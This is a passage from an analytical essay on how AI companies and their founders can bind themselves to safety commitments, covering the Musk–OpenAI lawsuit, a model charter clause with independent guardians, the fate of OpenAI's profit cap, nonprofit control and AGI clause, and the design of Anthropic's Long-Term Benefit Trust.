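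A charity has a public enforcer, the state attorney general, who doesn't lose money when a company puts safety first. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general and the nonprofit's directors can sue to enforce the board's duties, but donors can't. Tallarita objects that attorneys general are too busy and short-staffed to police nonprofits. OpenAI is a partial exception, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms from it before its 2025 reorganisation. But the reorganisation was conspicuous, and they may never hear about a skipped safety test.

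### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit business dismantled. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

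On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, or whether those promises could bind it. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

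The dispute about timing matters for any promise that a company abandons in stages. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. He filed in August 2024, so the jury's finding implies that he knew enough to sue by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. A plaintiff has little harm to show after the first small step, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious.

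Musk had an incentive to sue because he owned a competing AI company. Such an incentive is half of what Tallarita asks for, quoting James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". But a competitor is an unreliable enforcer of a mission. He gains from a lawsuit that slows OpenAI down whether or not it makes anyone safer, and he has no reason to sue over a lapse that his own company shares. OpenAI's lawyers also made Musk's motive central to their defence. An enforcer would be more convincing if he gained only when the company became safer, but nobody has yet designed such a role.

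### Whether law would bind any better

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, and lost their seats when he returned. In The Economist in May 2024, they concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called for governments to regulate AI. They are well informed about OpenAI because they saw its structure fail from the inside, but that one failure doesn't show that every structure would fail.

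Others have reached the same conclusion by argument. The Harvard chapter says that citizens who think AI is a serious threat to society should not leave the problem to private arrangements, because companies with fewer scruples will always be able to attract staff and investors. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Under such a law, a company could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. But if the company's usual directors could choose the members, McCallum's objection would also apply to the committee.

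His objection also applies to legislation, since a government that passes a law can repeal it. Officials can also renegotiate agreements. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure hurt its stock market listing. So the claim that only law can bind is too strong. The better argument for law is that many people who own no shares in the company normally have a say in changing the law, and that it can apply to rivals at the same time. A charter can't apply to rivals, so it can't relieve race pressure.

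One advantage of a charter is that founders can adopt it before legislators take an interest. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit seven years before ChatGPT. That choice later gave the attorneys general authority over the reorganisation, so the private structure was useful partly because it let public officials intervene. A founder who wants to be held to her word can choose a legal form with a public enforcer, but she must then accept the enforcer's decisions. Anthropic's founders chose a form that leaves enforcement mainly to stockholders.

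Tallarita wanted AI companies to experiment with ways of rewarding outsiders for enforcing safety while governments worked out what to do, though he thought the problem might be insoluble. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic's prospectus on a Lawfare podcast. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, introduces it as a conversation about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The listing largely meets one of Tallarita's earlier demands, that AI companies disclose as much as public companies do about their ownership, executive pay and major contracts. It does much less for enforcement, because although Anthropic's new stockholders have more information than before and the larger ones can sue, most of them presumably bought their shares to make money.

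## What a structure built for self-binding would need

Suppose a founder writes into her company's charter: "The company will not release a dangerous model." She means it, but the promise restrains nobody, because she decides which models are dangerous and can delete the promise whenever she likes. The theory of self-binding and the objections to it suggest nine features that an effective clause would need, and the clause below has all of them.

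| Feature | What the clause says | Temptation it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Names the temptation and the decision | We expect revenue and rivals to tempt us to release models too early. Only testing staff may use a new model until the guardians certify that it gives novices no real help in making biological weapons. If the tests are inconclusive, we wait. | Present bias |
| Starts early | This clause takes effect before we sell shares to outsiders. Every later investor accepts it in writing. | Strategic inconsistency |
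| No self-release | Any change to this clause, including this sentence, needs the guardians' consent. | Changed values |
| Independent guardian | The three guardians own no shares and receive a fixed fee. They choose their successors, and only a court can remove them. | Present bias, changed values |
| Timely information | We tell the guardians when we start training a model and give their technical staff full access. Without 60 days' notice, they cannot certify it. | Present bias |
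| Limited power | A refusal holds back one model and no other product. We keep a year's costs in cash. | Race pressure |
| No escape by leaving | Anyone who buys, licenses or receives a copy of the model accepts this clause. | Changed values, race pressure |
| Costly, public override | Two guardians may allow one uncertified release, two weeks after we publish our reasons. Founders who ask for this give 5% of their shares to an independent charity. | Race pressure that is real news |
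| Outside enforcer | An insurer that must pay for harm from our models may ask a court to stop a release that breaks this clause. | All four |

Suppose the founder adopts the clause while her company is small. Five years later, a new model gives testers real help in making a weapon, and the guardians refuse to certify it. A rival plans to launch in a month, and she badly wants to release her model first.

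### The decision and the date

If the clause were vaguer, she could argue that the model wasn't really dangerous. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, the economist Schelling (1984) advised people to set themselves rules with "bright lines and clear definitions", and to limit the kind of thing they do rather than the amount. It is easier to tell whether someone has smoked at all than whether he has smoked too much. A certificate is similarly easy to check, because the guardians have either signed it or they haven't.

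The judgement behind the certificate is harder. Anthropic found its own biological tests inconclusive, so a clause has to specify in advance what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. This clause makes the company wait, which will delay some harmless models. A founder who finds that too strict should choose a looser rule when she drafts the clause rather than on the day of a launch.

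Naming the temptation helps the guardians too. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he asks his graduate students, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" The guardians face the same problem when the founder calmly tells them that people have exaggerated the danger. She may be right, but if she wrote five years ago that she would probably say this once a rival got close, they have a reason to check.

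A founder also needs to create the structure early. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) reports the political scientist Adam Przeworski's warning that governments have usually heard the Sirens by the time they bind themselves. A new government might use European Union rules to bind itself to stop subsidising loss-making mines. If it waits until the miners are in revolt, it may have to bind itself to keep paying them. Similarly, a founder who waits until she has investors may end up with a structure that protects their returns.

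Self-binding can sometimes work even when it starts late. Sánchez-Cuenca also describes a ruler who knows from past wars that he will seize his subjects' money in the next one, so he gives up that power while he is at peace. An AI company could try this during a lull in the race, if one occurs.

### Who can undo it

The founder would amend the clause now if she could. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law meant to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic cuts. According to Sánchez-Cuenca, its main weakness was that Congress could repeal it as easily as it had passed it. Congress repealed it in 1990, and the deficit reached $265 billion the following year.

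A rule is more secure if it is easier to adopt than to change. A young company can adopt one easily because its founders own nearly all the shares and need few other people's agreement. The limits on amendment must also apply to the amendment rule itself. Germany's constitution forbids changes to some of its articles, but Sánchez-Cuenca argues that parliament could first amend the article that contains the ban.

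The person whose consent she needs must have different interests from hers. A partner with as many shares as she has would release her from the commitment as soon as they both wanted the money.

Yet the structure also needs some way out. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, imagined having arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone caught him smoking, and then learning that he was terminally ill and might as well smoke. He asked whether anyone could design an exit from a commitment "skillfully designed to make it impossible to back out". Two years later, his advice on self-command included the rule "Permit no exceptions." It is hard to provide an exit and also follow that rule, because a founder who is merely tempted can try to use any emergency exit.

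The clause reduces this conflict by letting her ask for an exception but leaving the decision to the guardians. The exception covers only one model, so she can't use a single crisis to get rid of the rule. Having to give up some of her own shares discourages her from asking before every launch until the guardians tire of refusing.

The two-week wait resembles procedures Schelling noticed in politics, such as public notice and a second reading of a bill. Such delays guard against a brief impulse but not against a race that lasts for years. The wait could also do harm in an emergency, so a founder who worries more about emergencies than about her own impulses should shorten it.

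### How much the guardians know

If the founder could replace the guardians, she would look for three who agreed with her. But Sánchez-Cuenca points out that guardians she can't control may use their power against her.

His example of a compromise is from 1934, when Congress let the president negotiate lower tariffs, but he could cut them by no more than half, and his authority ran out after three years unless Congress renewed it. The clause has a limit like the first, since it gives the guardians power over only one question. It omits the second because a founder who had to renew the guardians' authority could let it lapse just when they were about to refuse her.

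Independence makes it harder for the guardians to find out what is going on. In a theoretical study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), a friendly board communicates better with the chief executive, while an aggressive one has more reason to gather information itself. If the chief executive is well informed, shareholders do best with a board that is neutral or leans slightly her way. The head of an AI company is usually well informed, so this counts against appointing guardians who are hostile to her. Weiss adds that guardians who distrust the founders may block a safe product because they don't believe honest advice about it.

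But a founder who binds herself expects to be an unreliable source on this decision. The clause therefore gives the guardians their own technical staff. It also ensures that she gains nothing by keeping quiet about a model, since they can't certify one they haven't heard about. She could still leave out a worrying result that they don't know to ask for. A safety researcher who can speak to the guardians privately might help more with that than a fourth guardian would.

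### Pressure, departures and lawsuits

The founder might next tell the guardians that the company will collapse unless they give in. Weiss shows why this can work even on a perfect guardian. He imagines a start-up whose guardian cares only about the good of society. A safety feature would add 10 to the social value of the start-up's first product, but an investor the start-up depends on threatens to withdraw unless it releases the product immediately.

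If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the guardian releases it, because a bankrupt company would produce nothing, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, the guardian lets the company fail, and society loses the 5 that a safer version would have been worth. Only a guardian who cared about safety whatever the consequences would always resist, and Weiss thinks that would be bad for society too.

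The guardians can hold out more easily if a refusal doesn't threaten the company's survival. The clause lets the company keep selling its older models, and the cash reserve gives it time to find another investor. But a year's costs are an enormous sum for a leading AI developer, and investors may not want to pay for a reserve that weakens their bargaining position.

The founder might also leave, and a private charter is weakest against this. A strict charter does little if she can resign and build the same model elsewhere, just as a locked savings account does little for someone who also has a credit card. The clause covers copies of the model rather than barring her from competing, partly because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. She would have to train a new model, but she could use what she knows, and her best researchers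 might follow her.

Finally, she might break the rule, so someone else needs their own reason to enforce it. Schelling pointed out that American law won't let a health farm detain a guest who asks to leave, even if he agreed beforehand to be detained. But someone who wants discipline can join the army, which has its own reasons for keeping him.

An insurer that has to pay for the harm a model causes might play the army's role, because a dangerous release could cost it money. But it would be an imperfect enforcer, since it might accept a higher premium instead of going to court, and it would care less about a catastrophe so large that it couldn't pay the claims anyway. A public official with the power to sue could act in some of the cases where the insurer wouldn't.

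### Removing the temptation or resisting it

The clause helps the founder resist a temptation that she still feels. She could also try to remove the temptation, for example by capping her profits or giving away her shares. Gul and Pesendorfer give a reason to prefer removal. Someone who chooses a larger, later reward while a smaller, earlier one is available would be better off without the earlier option, because she would get the same reward without the effort of resisting. In a company, resisting might mean an argument before every launch, with staff and investors lobbying the guardians.

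How well removal works depends on how much of the temptation is money. The founder with β = 0.5 gained 6 at once by skipping a safety delay and counted the later loss as only 5. Suppose m of the 6 is money and the rest is ambition, status and relief at staying ahead. If she gives up the money, she gains 6 − m by skipping and will wait if this is less than 5, so m has to be more than 1. When competition raises the gain to 9, m has to be more than 4. If the extra 3 comes from fear of a rival, giving away her shares may no longer be enough.

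She may also have other ways to profit. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies in which Altman held interests, including the fusion start-up Helion. Corporate investors may also care more about early access to technology than about the returns that a cap limits. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. Weiss also cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

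A founder who has given away all her shares can still want to be the person who built the most powerful AI. She may trust her own judgement more, since nobody can accuse her of acting for money. A veto works whatever her motive, but only on the decisions it covers. The guardians in the example could block the release, but they couldn't stop her from moving half the safety researchers to product work.

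Neither approach removes the fear of rivals. Addressing that fear calls for a conditional promise. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of an agreement among American states to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. It takes effect only when enough states have joined, so no state has to go first. An AI company's charter could similarly contain a stricter limit that takes effect only when enough rivals have adopted it too.

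### What the list cannot show

A company could have all nine features even if its founders never doubted themselves. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) tried to write a one-line definition of a commitment device but couldn't, because whether an arrangement counts as one often depends on a person's motive as well as the terms she accepts. Someone might buy in bulk to save trips to the shop or to make herself stick to a plan. A founder might likewise adopt the clause to attract recruits or to restrain a co-founder.

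Sometimes nobody intends the restraint. Sánchez-Cuenca cites the idea that voters who pay little attention to politics change their opinions slowly, which makes them harder for politicians to manipulate. These voters are only saving effort, but they act as if they had committed themselves.

A founder who sincerely wants to be bound can also draft terms that are too weak. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. If she has underestimated how much she will want to stop, the penalty is too small to keep her running, and she walks and loses the money.

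The list can therefore show how well a structure fits self-binding, but it can't prove the founders' motives. A missing feature is much stronger evidence of those motives if the founders knew about the gap and could easily have closed it than if closing it would have required a law or a rival's consent.

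## Who could undo OpenAI's restraints, and what they did

By the end of July 2019 OpenAI had restrained itself in four ways. It had promised to help a careful rival that was close to building AGI, put a nonprofit's board in charge of the business, capped its investors' returns, and kept AGI out of the licence it sold to Microsoft. By December 2026 the cap and the AGI exclusion were gone. OpenAI still published the promise to help a rival but had given nobody a clear way to invoke it. The nonprofit still controlled the business, but its powers were narrower and two state attorneys general were watching it.

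### The profit cap

Under the cap, each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit was entitled to the rest. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive about $100 billion in total. Suppose these investors were paid first and only the nonprofit had any other claim. If OpenAI paid out $50 billion over its lifetime, the investors would receive all of it; if it paid out $500 billion, they would receive $100 billion and the nonprofit $400 billion. The table compares this with the 26% of ordinary stock that the nonprofit held after the cap was removed.

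| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stock below about $135 billion and with the cap above it. The actual threshold was higher, because later investors and employees also had claims. But the founders designed the cap for enormous success, and that is where the nonprofit gave up the most. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. The nonprofit did also receive a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't said how many.

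The cap was a weak restraint on greed from the start. The technology news site GeekWire found a July 2019 email from Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, among documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit. She noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling computing power to OpenAI, and the cap didn't apply to those sales.

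Later caps started lower. OpenAI negotiated them with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared. At 20% a year, a cap of 8 times the investment in 2025 would reach about 50 times by 2035, and an investor whose stake grew more slowly would get further from the cap every year.

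The cap on investors' profits was a term in their contracts, and all of them gained if OpenAI loosened it. The nonprofit was the only party with a reason to refuse. In October 2025 its board voted unanimously to replace the capped interests with ordinary stock.

Altman had given his reason that May. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes him as saying that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did. The argument is odd because if competition was going to hold down OpenAI's profits, the cap would seldom have applied, and keeping it would have cost investors little. A better argument is that investors pay for the small chance of a very large return, which OpenAI's competitors could offer them.

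### Nonprofit control

Investors couldn't vote out the nonprofit's directors, so the directors were the people most likely to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end it. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's unusual structure had made it harder to raise money.

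But the nonprofit was a Delaware charity with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal.

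In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings's office has a motive to take the credit, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also attributes the reversal to outside pressure, including a public letter asking the two officials to intervene.

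In late October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI under which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a class of voting stock called Class N. With this stock, the foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. The Group also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares with votes on directors.

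The strongest terms concern safety and security, where the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the Group but receives everything the Group's directors regularly see. The foundation can also call on the Group's researchers and models free of charge, and if the foundation and the Group disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

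OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. None of the 2019 restraints had such a term.

The restraints still have gaps. The foundation has its powers only while it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general 21 days before the foundation consents to a change of control, but an attorney general who objected could not veto the change and would have to go to court.

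Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. Because the foundation holds 26%, the other owners would need about nine-tenths of their own votes to reach two-thirds. That fraction is high, but it falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares that dilute the foundation's stake.

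The foundation also makes fewer decisions than before. Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the omission of lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

### AGI and the Microsoft licence

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license even those if doing so went against the mission. The nonprofit would govern AGI itself, so OpenAI might never sell it. OpenAI's board could deny Microsoft access to later models by declaring that the company had built AGI.

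In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, the $100 billion mentioned above, according to documents described in press reports that Willison cites. Under that definition, the clause had little to do with whether anyone should be selling the technology, because the nonprofit could not withhold AGI from Microsoft until OpenAI was able to pay Microsoft and the other early investors in full.

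In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. This took the judgement away from an interested party. The judgement also mattered much less than before, because Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not they were AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that only Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end earlier, when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

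In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

Both companies gained from the last revision. Microsoft secured its licence until 2032, though it was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The clause was supposed to protect the public, but the public was not a party to the contract, and the two companies could agree to cancel the clause. Laibson saw the same flaw in a fine agreed between friends, who can also agree to cancel it.

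### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI wrote the Charter and could rewrite it without anyone's permission. It didn't need to, because in 2019 it gave Microsoft a say over mergers, the most demanding way of keeping the Charter's promise. An internal OpenAI memo from that June, which GeekWire found among the court papers, lists any merger among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%. Three months earlier, OpenAI's founders had publicly said they were willing to merge.

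Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had put this promise at the top of a ranked list of safety demands, according to a New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman accepted the demand. As the Microsoft deal was closing, Amodei found the provision on mergers and confronted Altman, who denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. He now runs a competitor and is hardly a neutral witness to the conversation, but the court papers support his account of the veto. Even with the veto, OpenAI could have helped a rival with staff or computing power without merging.

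The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, in its original words. The California memorandum requires the Group to publish the Charter, and Delaware obtained a commitment that the Group would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called that commitment one of the key concessions. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the Group only if it were in the Group's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to explain how it would put the promise into practice.

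In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in April, the day before the Microsoft clause ended. He expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, but he doesn't mention stopping competition. He also promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but doesn't say whether the commitment to stop competing has changed. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's reporting, says that insiders no longer think the Charter guides the company's behaviour.

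The promise stands, but only as a published principle. An attorney general could cite it if OpenAI plainly ignored it, but would first have to show that a rival was close to AGI, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. OpenAI could dispute each of these points.

### Did the mission need the money?

OpenAI argues that it could not carry out its mission without capital, and that investors would not supply enough on the old terms. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor wrote that the new structure would let the company raise what it needed. The Charter gives this view some support, since it holds that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence over how AI affects society. Staying there had become very expensive. As part of the 2025 deal, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

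Investors had also written their objections into the terms of their funding. A large round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the reorganisation by the end of 2025. Obsolete cites reports that investors in two rounds could take back $26.6 billion if OpenAI didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates.

Those terms show that some investors objected to the old structure, and they also made that structure harder for OpenAI to keep. A company that accepts money on condition that it drops a restraint has a new commitment device that works against its earlier promise. By the time the nonprofit's board had to decide, refusing could have meant finding tens of billions of dollars.

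The critics reply that the nonprofit gave up too much. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interest in a company worth well over $500 billion and received about a quarter. He compares the negotiation to persuading a mugger to take only half your money. *Not For Private Gain* is more cautious, because outsiders can't calculate the old claim's value without knowing the caps, which OpenAI never published in full. It treats the compensation as adequate if the stock and the warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit had before, but considers this unlikely.

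The four questions about dropped promises give different answers for the cap and for nonprofit control.

OpenAI's leaders could have foreseen most of the reason for dropping the cap. They wrote in 2019 that they would need billions of dollars, and they created the cap to meet that need, but they misjudged the amount. The change favoured investors and employees with shares, including Brockman, though not Altman, who had no equity. The decision to remove the cap looks defensible. It was better than Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, because the board had independent financial advisers and two public officials with no stake reviewed the result. The nonprofit received something substantial in return, but the bargain looks doubtful because the public can't tell whether it was enough.

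The plan to end nonprofit control does much worse. In 2019 investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, so it was foreseeable that some would later dislike this condition. The plan would have freed executives from a board that had dismissed the chief executive a year earlier. In return the nonprofit would have received stock worth a reported $30 billion and a charitable programme, neither of which would have let it stop a dangerous release. Unlike the investors and executives, the attorneys general had no stake in the plan, and OpenAI dropped it after they reviewed it.

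The outcome is the best test of OpenAI's defence. The nonprofit kept control and the investors stayed. The reorganisation valued the company at $500 billion, and by June 2026 Fortune (2026) valued it at $852 billion. So OpenAI could raise enormous sums with a nonprofit in charge of its board, which suggests that the December 2024 plan would have given it more freedom than the mission required. The test is imperfect because the nonprofit's control was weaker than before and the cap had gone. Investors might well have left if OpenAI had kept the cap too.

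### Whose consent OpenAI needed

| Restraint | Whose consent a change needed | What they had to lose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | The nonprofit's board and the investors | The nonprofit lost its claim to the largest profits; investors lost nothing | Gone since October 2025 |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board and Microsoft, with two attorneys general able to sue | The attorneys general had no money at stake | Narrower, but enforceable in court |
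| AGI clause | OpenAI and Microsoft | Each gave up something it valued less than what it got | Gone since April 2026 |
| Promise to help a rival | OpenAI | Nothing | Published, with no procedure for using it |

Of OpenAI's restraints, nonprofit control survived best, and it was the one outsiders were most able and willing to enforce. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but the reorganisation needed its approval, and it used that power to negotiate its own stake and licence. The attorneys general used their power to keep the foundation in charge of safety. Whatever legal force remains in OpenAI's promise to help a rival also comes from the attorneys general.

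A company with no such outsider can drop a restraint quietly. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI, Musk's AI company, registered as a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the public benefit form) and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The company still described itself to a court as a benefit corporation in November 2024 and again in May 2025.

Outside enforcement is only part of the explanation. The profits above the cap belonged to a charity, so the attorneys general could have fought for the cap as well, but they accepted stock instead. One likely reason is that a financial adviser can judge whether 26% of a company is a fair price for a claim on its profits, whereas nobody can price the power to stop a dangerous release. Enforcers also choose what to protect, and neither attorney general saved the clause on AGI. Not For Private Gain argued that nonprofit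 governance of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

### Nine directors on two boards

The remaining restraints are weakest where the foundation oversees the company, because the two have nearly the same directors. Nine of the foundation's 11 board members, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board. The foundation's main power is to replace the Group's directors, so most of its board members would be judging their own work as Group directors.

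OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. That is a reasonable aim for running a company but an odd one for a guardian, who is useful only when the two conflict. The California memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The Group's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

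OpenAI's nonprofit board once dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen therefore goes too far in calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged another dismissal extremely unlikely, since Altman had a much firmer hold on the later board. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors' first loyalty is to the business, the foundation's power to choose them will mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

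Recent board appointments are mixed evidence on whether OpenAI's restraints will hold. In July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined the boards of both the foundation and the Group while OpenAI was considering a 2027 stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). On 9 September, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who sits on its board and safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

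Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did early work on training models from human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's AI standards centre. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with this kind of expertise who was independent of the Group. In the announcement, the OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. One of those commitments was to have, within a year, a second director who served only the foundation.

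*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, calls the appointment, made six weeks before the deadline, the bare minimum. It suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity during an uproar over its safety practices. The settlement's wording also supports the criticism. California's text referred to a "current" director serving only on the foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that one of its directors would "transition" to that role. It appointed a newcomer instead, so no existing director had to give up a seat at the company.

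Still, the settlement led to a safety specialist getting a vote on the committee that can halt a release, and without the settlement OpenAI would have had no deadline to meet. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then step in. To do that well, its part-time directors will need help keeping up with thousands of employees, which is why Not For Private Gain called for the committee to have its own full-time staff.

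The foundation also has a conflict of interest as a guardian. It is the richest charity in the country, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that wealth is presumably OpenAI stock. The warrant pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the foundation favour speed. The old structure had a similar problem, since the nonprofit owned everything above the cap and so had the most to gain from an enormous success.

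Some people on the investors' side take the foundation's powers seriously. In July 2026 a commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay or set conditions on OpenAI's listing until the company disclosed the risks of its governance. It complained that the foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's articles don't define. A determined committee could use that vagueness to read its powers broadly, but executives could equally use it to keep the committee out of a decision.

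Outsiders can't easily find out which is happening. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company governs itself because it has to publish so little. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still waiting for the first annual public report required by the settlement. California's attorney general can learn more, because his office is entitled to meet senior executives every quarter and a committee of the foundation's board twice a year.

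## Who can change or overrule Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business partly because two attorneys general could go to court over it. At Anthropic, the company and its larger stockholders hold the power to enforce the Long-Term Benefit Trust's terms, but they are also the parties the trust is supposed to restrain. It therefore matters a lot who can change those terms.

### The 2023 design

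Anthropic planned for independent oversight almost from the start, which fits the idea of self-binding. Its first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023, and Anthropic used the time in between to look for weaknesses in the design.

The committee became the trust, whose special shares are called Class T stock. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Morley and colleagues wrote that they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a similar rule in the final prospectus, where the trustees decide by majority vote and give advance notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. The company can therefore object to a new trustee but apparently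 can't block the appointment.

The trust gained its board seats in steps. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, it was due its third director in May 2027 or once Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, and Anthropic raised the money before that date. Anthropic phased in the seats because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought young companies work best with few people to consult. Tying the seats to fundraising also suits self-binding, because the trust gained power as the temptation it was meant to guard against grew.

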